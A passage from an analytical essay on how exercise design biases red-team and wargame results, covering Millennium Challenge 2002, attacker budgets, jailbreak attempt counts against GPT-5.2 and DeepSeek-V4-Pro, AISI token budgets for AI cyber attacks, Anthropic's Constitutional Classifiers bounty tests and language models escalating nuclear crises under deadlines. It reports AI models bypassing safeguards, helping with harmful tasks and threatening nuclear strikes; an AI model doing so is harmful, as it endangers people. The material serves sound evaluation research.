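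Van Riper also announced on 29 July that he would use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not fit the personality written for Red's commander. When Red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August, control replied that Blue's response would involve material too highly classified for the exercise. Two days later the senior adviser to Blue took over decisions about where Red kept its chemical weapons, although Blue was trying to destroy them.

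Control scripted more of Red's actions in August. Blue had to capture four disputed islands but could not assemble enough force to attack them all, so control told Red to script the surrender of two. Van Riper offers three explanations for Blue's difficulty: the designers had made Red too strong, the net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate, or the models had counted Red troops as alive who should have been dead. Only the second would be evidence against the concepts, and nobody could tell which explanation was true once the two islands had surrendered.

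Blue was meanwhile hunting Red's commander. His location had been in the simulation since 1 August, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August, the exercise controllers scripted his location each day until a special operations raid killed him on 9 August, as planned.

Van Riper rated how far each restriction would affect an assessment of the concepts, and he described these ratings as subjective.

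| What control did | Finding it affected | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Let Blue deploy unopposed before play | Whether Blue can get into a defended region | Moderate |
| Barred major Red attacks at night | Whether Blue can cope with an enemy active around the clock | Significant |
| Gave Blue interceptors that would not have existed | How well missile defence works | "Absolutely no conclusions" to be drawn |
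| Reduced Blue's ship losses | What the campaign would cost Blue | Results differ depending on whose losses analysts use |
| Replaced Red's commander | Whether the concepts work against an enemy who adapts | Very significant |
| Forbade chemical weapons | Whether Blue can handle unconventional attacks | Significant |
| Scripted the surrender of two islands | Whether Blue can concentrate enough force | Moderate alone; very significant with the other scripting |
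| Scripted the location of Red's commander | Whether Blue's intelligence can find a leader | Very significant |

The rating for the unopposed deployment looks too low. Red's plan to keep Blue out of the region depended heavily on attacking while Blue's forces were still arriving, and the exercise's controllers removed that opportunity before the first day.

### The organisers' defence

Kernan argued mainly that the schedule left no time to deal with a nerve gas attack by Red. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for operations in Afghanistan and elsewhere. In a real war, he said, a commander who found the landing zone contaminated would wait for the gas to clear or land somewhere else. Blue could do neither on an American training range with borrowed aircraft. Letting Red use the gas would therefore have forced Blue either to cancel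 or to do something no real commander would do, and both results would have been artificial.

This is a good reason to go ahead with the live landing, but a weaker one for counting it as a Blue success. Kernan told the same reporters that he would prefer to test such concepts mainly in simulation, where staff can stop and rerun an event without wasting the troops' time. In principle, control could have simulated the gas attack separately while the paratroopers jumped as scheduled, but this was difficult because the command had designed the exercise to tie the simulated battle to the live one.

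Restarting the fleet is easier to defend. The strike came three days after play began on 24 July, and stopping there would have left most of the planned experiments undone and thousands of people with nothing to do. A restart does no harm if the organisers record the first outcome as a finding and treat what follows as a second exercise, whose findings hold only on the assumption that Blue survived.

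Some of the interventions also helped the command observe what it wanted to. Kernan said he had forced Blue into a risky raid because he cared less about whether it succeeded than whether the commander could gather intelligence and plan at very short notice. A scripted emergency is a reasonable way to observe that, for the same reasons that scripts work well in training.

Kernan rejected the charge that control had arranged the outcome, telling reporters, "We did not preconceive anything." But the command later acknowledged in its postmortem that the constraints on Red had eventually scripted the end state and ensured a Blue operational victory. It therefore agreed with Van Riper on the central factual point. The remaining dispute is about why control intervened and what the results were still worth.

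### Van Riper as a witness

Van Riper had a stake in how the exercise was judged. He had commanded the losing side, control had overruled him in front of his own staff, and his report defends his strategy as well as criticising the exercise. He also saw only Red's half of the game, because control had removed Blue's data from his computer. He complains that Blue made almost no attempt to influence Red's troops or public through broadcasts and leaflets. Control staff told him afterwards that Blue had run many such operations, but nobody had passed the material on to Red. His complaint is good evidence that the exercise failed to deliver this material, but it does not reliably show what Blue tried to do.

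He is more credible where he quotes control's messages or gives figures that weaken his case. He reports the correction that removed the cruiser from his list of victims, and he concedes that the organisers could not have let peace talks succeed, because the exercise would then have had no war to simulate.

Cash told reporters that using chemical weapons made no sense for the character the command had created. Van Riper replies that the character came from the command's own profile of the enemy, which clearly included a willingness to use gas if Blue invaded. It is hard to say who was right without seeing the profile. But the organisers gave three reasons for refusing to allow chemical weapons: the character, the classification rules and, in Kernan's account, the aircraft schedule. The schedule would have ruled out gas whatever the profile contained, so it was probably the decisive reason.

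### What the exercise could still support

Van Riper concluded that the command could present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures. He was right about Blue's victory. Red was no longer free to beat Blue from 29 July, so Blue's win was not evidence about rapid decisive operations.

Blue's failures are stronger evidence than its successes, because most of the rules favoured Blue. The best example is the strike of 27 July. The operational net assessment was supposed to warn Blue's staff of such an attack, but Blue did not react when Red rehearsed the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said that the staff had "absolutely no idea" of what was coming, although their commander suspected it. The misplaced ships and disabled defences cannot explain this failure, because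 it happened before any simulated missile landed.

It was still one failure by one staff. The headquarters that had trained for eighteen months to lead Blue went to Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks to prepare. A better-prepared staff might have read the same assessment correctly. Even so, the command took the result seriously. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, it put forward only two of the four main concepts and held back the net assessment and effects-based operations for more work. That counts against the idea that the exercise was a sham designed to approve everything.

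Some technical results hardly depended on Red. Blue's commander planned the landings from an aircraft while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and he lost communications for only about fifteen minutes as he transferred to a ship. This shows that the equipment worked, but not how well it would work against an enemy trying to jam it. The shared information network also did well, but the command had given every participant the same hardware and software, which real forces did not have. Van Riper's verdict is too broad for findings like these, and he acknowledges that Red could not observe the technical and procedural trials.

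Other apparent successes need checking one by one. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander praised a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign that the net assessment could identify a few vital targets and make a large attack unnecessary. Van Riper reports that the information had come from special operations staff within control, and that someone later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. In September Cash told reporters that the commander had gone after two individuals, instead of using a much larger force, because of the assessment. He may have been describing the same operation. If so, he was crediting the concept with information that control had supplied.

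### How sponsors, superiors and senior players apply pressure

An exercise can drift towards the answer its backers hope for without anyone ordering a false result. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, describes three groups of senior people who can push a game's design in that direction: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who commissioned it. His analysis rests largely on his experience working on wargames at the Naval War College, and it does not measure how often such pressure changes a result.

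Part of the problem is that senior officers may know a great deal about operations but usually know much less about designing games, and any who once knew how to design them have since spent years managing people. They often propose changes during play, when the director has no time to work out the side effects. Downes-Martin recalls watching a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play. The director lacked the skill and nerve to object, so the changes went ahead and seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored the game.

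The other part is conflict of interest. Downes-Martin borrows three risk factors from the physicist David Goodstein's study of scientific fraud: the people involved thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. He argues that all three may be present in any wargame on an important national security question. A superior may want to give the sponsor a welcome answer, and the sponsor or a senior player may already have a solution to promote.

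Joint Forces Command was exposed to all of this. Cash's directorate had both developed the concepts and designed the experiment, and the command assembled the roughly 200 people who analysed the results. Cash told reporters that the services had paid attention because political leaders had linked the outcome to future budgets. An exercise of that size was never going to be repeated to check the answer. This doesn't prove that control intervened to protect the concepts, and most of its recorded reasons for intervening concern aircraft, computers and staff shortages. But when a practical problem had several possible solutions, the people choosing belonged to an organisation that needed Blue to carry on.

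The same warning applies to Van Riper, who was also a senior player. A Red commander who treats the game as a contest to win can ruin a game designed to study something else. Downes-Martin recommends that the director meet candidates for such roles early, explain the sponsor's objectives, adopt any good suggestions then, and recruit only people who agree to play the game as designed. Kernan said he had picked Van Riper for being controversial, but that Van Riper had not known about some of the practical limits on the schedule.

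The director should also interview the sponsor in person and ask what the sponsor wants, why, and why nobody has provided it already. Downes-Martin once insisted on such a meeting, and the sponsor flatly contradicted his own staff's account of his top priority. The director's funding should come from outside the sponsor's organisation, and the director should have no career stake in the result. If superiors still order a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage, obey, and record in the final report who asked for the change and what effect it had.

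## The attacker's budget

Organisers of any staged attack have to decide what resources Red gets. That decision can affect the result as much as the quality of the defence does, as it did in the invented company network when Red could send thirty emails instead of two.

### What an attacker can spend

Organisers can set each of the six resources in an attack budget too low or too high for the attacker they have in mind.

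| Resource | A budget that is too small | A budget that is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Red cannot buy a copy of the target's alarm to practise on | A government laboratory pays for whatever Red requests |
| People | One tester stands in for a gang of specialists | Thirty testers stand in for one person |
| Skill | Trainees play an intelligence service | Leading experts play an amateur |
| Inside information | Red knows nothing about a site whose staff it could have bribed | Red reads the guards' plans |
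| Attempts | Play ends after one failure | Red tries thousands of times and nobody closes its account |
| Computation | An AI model hits a limit halfway through a task | A tester runs more computation than the attacker could afford |

A competent Red can leave spare resources unused, so a larger budget should not reduce its chance of success. An exercise therefore understates the threat if Red's budget is smaller than the real attacker's, and overstates it if Red's budget is larger. The same exercise can do both, depending on which attacker the claim is about. A week's work by two skilled testers probably understates what an intelligence service could do and overstates what a casual amateur could.

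People are a partial exception, because every extra member of a real conspiracy might make a mistake or talk to the police, while extra testers add no such risk. A large Red team can therefore exaggerate the danger even from a gang that could recruit just as many people.

One resource can also replace another. Red may avoid dozens of blind attempts by buying the patrol schedule from a guard, so organisers who allow only three attempts but hand over the schedule have not set a small budget.

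### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified material. American officials were worried about how many more countries, including an unknown "Nth country," might acquire the bomb. The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a design, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

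David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work just after finishing their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the team had open literature, unclassified technical support and time on the laboratory's computers. The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of work.

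The laboratory took unusual care to keep inside information from the physicists. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. Even so, their report has a section on possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in published work. Censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much any leaks helped.

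The physicists' skill was less typical of what an ordinary country would have. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory was selective, and he ranked all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The project ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". Frank told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on roughly the scale of Hiroshima. But the experiment tested only the design work, which was the cheapest part of the programme. Nobody built the bomb or had to obtain the plutonium. An appendix to the report estimated that plutonium production facilities would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

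A State Department notice accurately described the result as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time. The broader conclusion, that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, goes further than the evidence because a country has to complete every step, not just the design. If it had a 90% chance of designing a bomb but only a 5% chance of getting the plutonium, its chance of doing both would be 4.5%. Decades later, Selden attached a large condition when he said that terrorists might manage it if they were technically skilled and had "a lot of resources".

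The experiment may also have made the design work look slower than it needed to be. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain pointed out in a critique that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

### Project Bacchus

The Pentagon's Project Bacchus is a clearer case of an attacker with too much help. Between 1998 and 2000, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency used equipment that anyone could buy to set up a small germ factory in an old recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. The factory made harmless bacteria as a stand-in for anthrax. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) reports that the project cost $1.6 million and included two tests.

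Pentagon officials said the project showed how easily a terrorist or rogue nation could build such a plant (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*). Tara O'Toole, who helped create a 2005 exercise about a smallpox attack, later said that about four people had done the work, only one of whom had any training in biology.

The real team was much stronger. Eight to ten people worked on site. Many had postgraduate degrees, including one with a doctorate in microbiology. The organisers had picked them to give the team every skill it needed. Four or five experienced weapons specialists checked the work for mistakes, down to the position of a decimal point. The same group had already done the exercise in an earlier secret project.

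All this help made sense, because the agency wanted to know whether investigators could find a hidden factory from the signs it gave off. The final S in the exercise's official name, BACUS, stands for "signatures". If the factory had failed, there would have been nothing to detect. Its success was therefore a condition of the exercise, like the free password in the company-network example, and is very little evidence about whether terrorists would succeed unaided.

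The organisers also left out the most dangerous steps, which were obtaining a lethal germ, working with it safely and spreading it. An agency spokeswoman told AlterNet that someone like her, with no technical background, would find even the work in the hall difficult. The project is fair evidence that commercial equipment was available and affordable. The exercise was designed to test detection, but the agency kept those results secret.

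### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

The calculation for the emails in the company network applies to any series of independent tries that all have the same chance p of working. The chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, Red has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a more than 99% chance in 500. Under these conditions, even a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 won't stop a patient attacker for long.

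The formula fails when people apply an average success rate to targets that differ in vulnerability. Suppose 90% of targets can never be broken, and each try against the other 10% works one time in ten. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries per target will break only about 10% of the targets.

| Tries per target | Broken if every target has p = 1% | Broken if 10% of targets have p = 10% and the rest have p = 0 |
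|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

This error always understates how often Red fails. For two or more tries, the chance that they all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average across targets is higher than its value at the average p unless all the targets are equally weak.

A tester who makes one try at each of 1,000 targets would expect about ten successes whether every target has a 1% chance of breaking per try, or a tenth of the targets have a 10% chance and the rest can't be broken. Trying each of the ten broken targets another ten times would help distinguish the two cases, because it would produce about one more success in the first and about ten more in the second.

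The difference matters most when Red wants a particular target. A thief who would accept any of the 1,000 targets and tries each one once has a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success, whichever column of the table is correct. An attacker who wants one specific bank's records, however, may be unable to get them no matter how often they try.

Real tries are often not independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, while one who loses their account after the third failure can't make a fourth try.

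### Counting attempts to the first success

In AI red-teaming, researchers can measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes tests with 30 known *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards. For each harmful request, the researchers tried one jailbreak after another, starting with those that had the best past record, until one worked or they had made five attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, they succeeded on 36% of requests at the first attempt, 69% within three and 77% within five.

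If the attempts had been independent, each with a 36% chance of success, the success rate would have been 74% within three attempts and 89% within five. The actual rates were lower, as expected if some requests are harder than others. But the attacks further down the list also had weaker records, which could explain the shortfall too, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 92% of requests on the first attempt and 99% within five. GPT-5.2 looks 56 percentage points safer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro after one attempt, but only 22 points safer after five.

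Better information can make up for having few attempts. When a language model chose the order of attacks to suit each request, first-attempt success against GPT-5.2 behind one added defence rose by 19 points. Success within five attempts rose by only 5 points, because a tester with more attempts can start with the wrong attack and still succeed with a later one.

The researchers also report the average number of attempts used, which was 1.14 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When all five attempts at a request fail, it counts as five, although a sixth might have succeeded or no number might have been enough. The average therefore gives little information about targets that usually withstand the attack.

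*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) handles those survivors with survival analysis, the statistics medical researchers use for the time until a patient dies or relapses. A patient still alive when the study ends counts as having survived at least that long. Here the "patient" is an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks. An automated attacker tries up to ten strategies to get the agent to help with a harmful task, each over up to ten turns of conversation.

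A "discovery curve" plots D(s), the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded within the first s strategies. Adding up D(s) for all ten strategies gives a score that is higher when successes come earlier. Suppose two agents both end with a 50% attack success rate. If all the successes against the first agent come with the first strategy, its score is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the successes against the second agent are spread evenly across the ten strategies, its score is 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 0.50 = 2.75. The attacker generally has to try more strategies to succeed against the second agent, which the final success rate doesn't show.

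In these tests, changing the attacker's method made much more difference than doubling its attempts. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how fully an agent carried out harmful tasks, the Qwen3-Next model scored 35 when it received single requests, 68 when the automated attacker had five strategies, and 73 when the attacker had ten. A rival attack system built for chatbots also had five strategies but reached only 27.

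### Token budgets

When an AI agent plays Red, testers usually limit its computation in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and the security company Irregular studied the effect of these limits on agents trying to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

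Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Further gains therefore become increasingly expensive, but a run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal gang could easily afford that, so a test with a much smaller limit is likely to understate what such a gang could do.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, explains why a cap affects the longest tasks first. An agent uses tokens whenever it reads a result, chooses a command or repairs a mistake, and longer tasks have more of these steps. For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it with the time a skilled human would need. The tokens required rose roughly in line with the human time, though with a lot of variation.

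Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent needs one million tokens for each hour a human would take. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would then make every task longer than two and a half hours impossible, even for an agent with all the necessary skills. The results would make the agent look incapable of longer tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a real example. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Similarly, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

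The cap also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI uses the "80% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

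Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that doubled every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if it were 60% steeper. A government that relied on results from the smaller budget would underestimate both what the models could do and how soon newer models would surpass them.

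The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described its cyber tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour estimate seems to exceed the length of any task used to produce it. AISI had good reason to keep the smaller cap for tracking progress, because it wanted to compare models tested at different times, and without a cap the newest ones succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. It said that the capped figures understated what the models could do.

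More computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. In the cyber tests, older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did. AISI notes that results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents, suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks.

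Even where more tokens raise the success rate, an attacker may not want to pay for them. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 20% of the time and a $40 run 25% of the time. The costs per success are $200, $50 and $160. A thief with many possible victims would choose the $10 runs. But a tester who tried only $10 runs would miss the tasks that only the $40 runs can solve, and those matter if the attacker is a government that wants one particular target.

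### Human effort and the Constitutional Classifiers

Testers' time is harder to standardise than tokens, because one person can achieve in an hour what takes another a hundred. Two tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show the difficulty. Both tested Constitutional Classifiers, a type of defence that uses separate AI filters to screen what users send to a model and what it sends back. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions.

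The first test was a closed programme for invited participants. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that worked on all ten test questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic would have struggled to put it into everyday use.

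In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

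| | Closed test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | About 16 | About 11 |
| Period | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

Opening the test to more people may have exposed a weakness that the invited testers had missed, but Anthropic had also changed the system and the questions, and all the public questions concerned chemical weapons. The difference could also be due to chance. If people found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 44% chance (e^(−3,000/3,700)) of finding none in 3,000 hours, so the two results are compatible with defences of equal strength.

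Only about one person in 85 cleared all eight questions in the public test, so the average participant mattered little. An exercise that recruited a hundred typical participants but missed the few exceptional ones would have reported a much stronger defence. Prize money can help attract such people, although $20,000 may not interest someone who could earn more by selling the method.

The public participants also had help that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that both choices made the test easier than a real attack. They were sensible for finding weaknesses, but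 they make the 3,700 hours a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

Anthropic has since replaced the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming on the new version without a universal jailbreak. It also measures how often testers find vulnerabilities and how long they take to find the first one, which is more informative than a simple pass. But 1,700 hours is less than half the effort spent on the earlier system's public test, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is not by itself evidence that the new version is stronger.

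Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarises the earlier testing as a bounty programme in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This summary merges two tests with different budgets and results. Anthropic now also offers bounties for universal jailbreaks in the systems its customers use, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, partly to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. Participants in the public test did not face that monitoring.

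## Exercise length, deadlines and warning

If Anthropic had closed the public test of its filters after five days instead of seven, it would have reported no universal jailbreak. The time organisers allow can therefore decide a result, just as the number of attempts can. Time is harder to discuss clearly than the number of attempts, because people use "time horizon" to mean several different things.

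### Four meanings of "time horizon"

| Meaning | Example | Bias it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| How long play lasts | A crisis game takes three hours | Play stops before Red can finish or Blue can respond |
| How much simulated time play covers | Three weeks of an invented war | Later effects, such as reinforcements, never count |
| How far ahead the players plan | A commander saves missiles for next month | Players who expect play to end soon use up what a real commander would save |
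| How long a task takes a skilled person | A hacking task that takes an expert 14 hours | Readers mistake a measure of difficulty for the time an attacker needs |

Speeding up the clock, as the control team did in the CSIS Taiwan games, lets an exercise cover a whole campaign but removes the waiting, lost sleep and second thoughts that shape real decisions. Decisions about timing can also favour one side, as in Millennium Challenge 2002, where the control team skipped 17 simulated days and barred major Red attacks at night.

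The players' planning horizon depends partly on when they expect play to end, whereas task length measures how hard a job is. AISI's 14-hour estimate for the most capable models, for example, is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the models worked. A model might finish such a task much faster, and a human amateur might need weeks.

When AI developers describe the attackers they worry about, they use lengths of time both for how long an attacker would work and for how hard a task is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. Magic's policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing, which is a reason to let Red work for three months. Meta's policy refers to something that would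 take teams of human experts a month or more to find. That month is a measure of difficulty, and testing whether a model can do the same work might take an afternoon.

### Extra time can help either side

An attack that needs 30 days cannot succeed in a 14-day exercise, but each extra day gives Blue another chance to catch Red. If Blue has a 5% chance of catching Red each day, its chance of catching Red within n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% over 5 days and 64% over 20. Even with no time limit, Red would complete the 30-day attack only about 21% of the time.

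A longer exercise can make the target look weaker or stronger, depending on what the organisers count. Suppose Red needs ten days to copy a database and then stays on the network, and Blue still has a 5% chance of catching it each day.

| Exercise length | Red copies the database | Blue catches Red |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0% | 23% |
| 10 days | 60% | 40% |
| 20 days | 60% | 64% |

Extending play from five days to ten makes the network look much weaker if the organisers report how often Red steals the data. Extending it from ten days to twenty does not change how often Red steals the data, but it makes Blue look better if the organisers report how often Blue detects Red. In 24% of the 20-day runs, Blue detects Red only after Red has stolen the database.

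A short exercise can also change how Red attacks. Suppose a careful attack takes 20 days at a 5% daily risk of detection, so it succeeds 36% of the time. If Red has only five days, it may have to move fast and accept a 30% daily risk, which cuts its chance of success to 17%. The organisers would see Blue catch a rushed attack and could conclude that Blue would also catch a careful one.

### The twelve-week minimum for bank tests

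SureCloud, which sells compliance software, says an ordinary penetration test takes days to weeks. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), many large banks and other important financial firms must also undergo a much longer "threat-led" test. Testers study the criminals and governments likely to attack the firm, then imitate their methods on its live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the active attack to last at least 12 weeks, so that testers have time to carry out every stage.

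The Commission based the twelve-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, a testing framework run by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area. They updated the framework on 11 February 2025 to align it with DORA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025). ECB guidance (2025) on joint work between attackers and defenders refers to the same minimum.

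The attack is only part of the process. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks, and the ECB (2025) framework allows up to six months for preparation. SureCloud's estimate of about six months for the whole test therefore assumes the firm prepares quickly.

Twelve weeks can still give testers less time than it seems. A test must include at least three attack scenarios, so if the testers run them one after another, each gets about four weeks. In exceptional circumstances the testers and defenders may finish the exercise by working together, and that time also counts towards the twelve-week minimum.

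Testers who get stuck may also receive a "leg-up" from control, such as access to an internal network. This saves the time a patient attacker might have spent getting in and lets the test reach the later stages. But the result doesn't show how often a real attacker would get that far. A good report would state which stages the testers completed without help.

Blue must not know that a test is under way. The Commission expects staff who knew about it to be more alert than usual, which would alter the outcome. Control therefore tells Blue only after the attack phase has ended. A longer test is harder to keep secret. At a 5% daily chance of detection, a Red active inside the network for all 84 days would have a 99% chance of being caught. If staff notice the attack, control has to propose a way to continue without revealing the test.

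The Commission describes penetration tests as a detailed and useful check for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. A short test is not biased in itself, but a bank draws a biased conclusion if it takes a clean result from one week's work on one system as evidence that a patient gang could not rob it.

### Warning, mobilisation and long wars

Wargame designers set how much warning Blue gets by choosing the day play begins. In a game that opens with the first missile, Blue has only the forces already in place. Starting two weeks earlier lets Blue call up reservists and move aircraft, if its commanders recognise the danger and are willing to act.

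The length of a game and the warning Blue receives can determine which side ends with more units. Suppose Red attacks with 100 units, Blue has 60 in place and adds 10 a week, and neither side takes losses. After three weeks Blue has 90 units and is still outnumbered. If Blue had mobilised during two weeks' warning, it would start with 80 units and have 110 after three weeks. It would also reach 110 without warning if the organisers let the game run for five weeks.

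Short games can also favour the defender. If Blue has enough missiles for three weeks of fighting, it will never run out in a three-week game. The game also won't test whose factories can replace the losses, or whether allies and voters will support a second year of war. Players have little reason to protect a shipyard whose next ship would arrive after the game ends, so even their early moves may differ from those of a government expecting a long war.

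The Taiwan games had part of this problem, since most runs were still undecided when play stopped. Organisers could extend the simulated time by making later turns represent months, but the findings would then depend more on the rules for production and recruitment. They could also start a separate game in the sixth month of the war. Its findings would depend on the assumed starting position, though organisers could vary that position from run to run.

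### When players know which turn is last

Players who expect to meet again have a reason to hold back, because a victim can retaliate. That reason disappears on the last turn. Suppose a surprise attack gains Red 5 points at once, but Blue's retaliation takes 2 points from Red on every later turn. If Red attacks with three turns to come, it loses 1 point overall. With two to come it gains 1 point, and on the final turn it keeps all 5.

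Blue can work this out too. If it expects an attack near the end, it has a reason to strike first, which may lead Red to attack even earlier. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Real players rarely follow it all the way back to the first turn, but even a few steps can fill the end of a game with attacks that the crisis itself would not have caused.

Organisers can weaken the effect by hiding the end or making it random. If there is a 90% chance of another turn after each one, players can always expect an average of nine more. Red would then lose an expected 18 points to retaliation, far more than the 5 it gains. With random endings, however, some games will stop before anything interesting has happened.

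A deadline biases the findings when it comes only from the organisers' schedule, such as the end of a room booking. Blue may simply hold out until the organisers stop the exercise, or Red may take a gamble that no real attacker would need to take. A deadline is appropriate when the real situation has one, as when a government faces an ultimatum or a burglar has to leave before the morning shift arrives.

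### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives an example of how differently players can behave under a deadline, although its players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

Both sides chose at the same time on every turn from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could do something else. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Random accidents sometimes turned a nuclear action into a more extreme one. Nine games had no stated deadline but ended after at most 40 turns. The scenario set a time limit in the other twelve.

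| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most. Payne scored each action on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's most extreme action per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (above a threat of strategic nuclear strikes). In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to beating GPT-5.2 on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its chosen actions to that level.

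Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, as one would expect if the approaching end prompted the gambles, but the other half ended well before the limit.

The deadline may not explain the whole change, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts of power between states. Those with deadlines included a government fighting for survival and a state that feared a first strike, either of which might provoke extreme moves even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges this, but argues that the models behaved too consistently across scenarios for the details of each to explain their behaviour. The deadline is therefore a likely cause, but rerunning each scenario with only the time limit changed would provide much better evidence.

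The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games against other models, all six would have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because GPT-5.2 was singled out only after the results for all three models were known.

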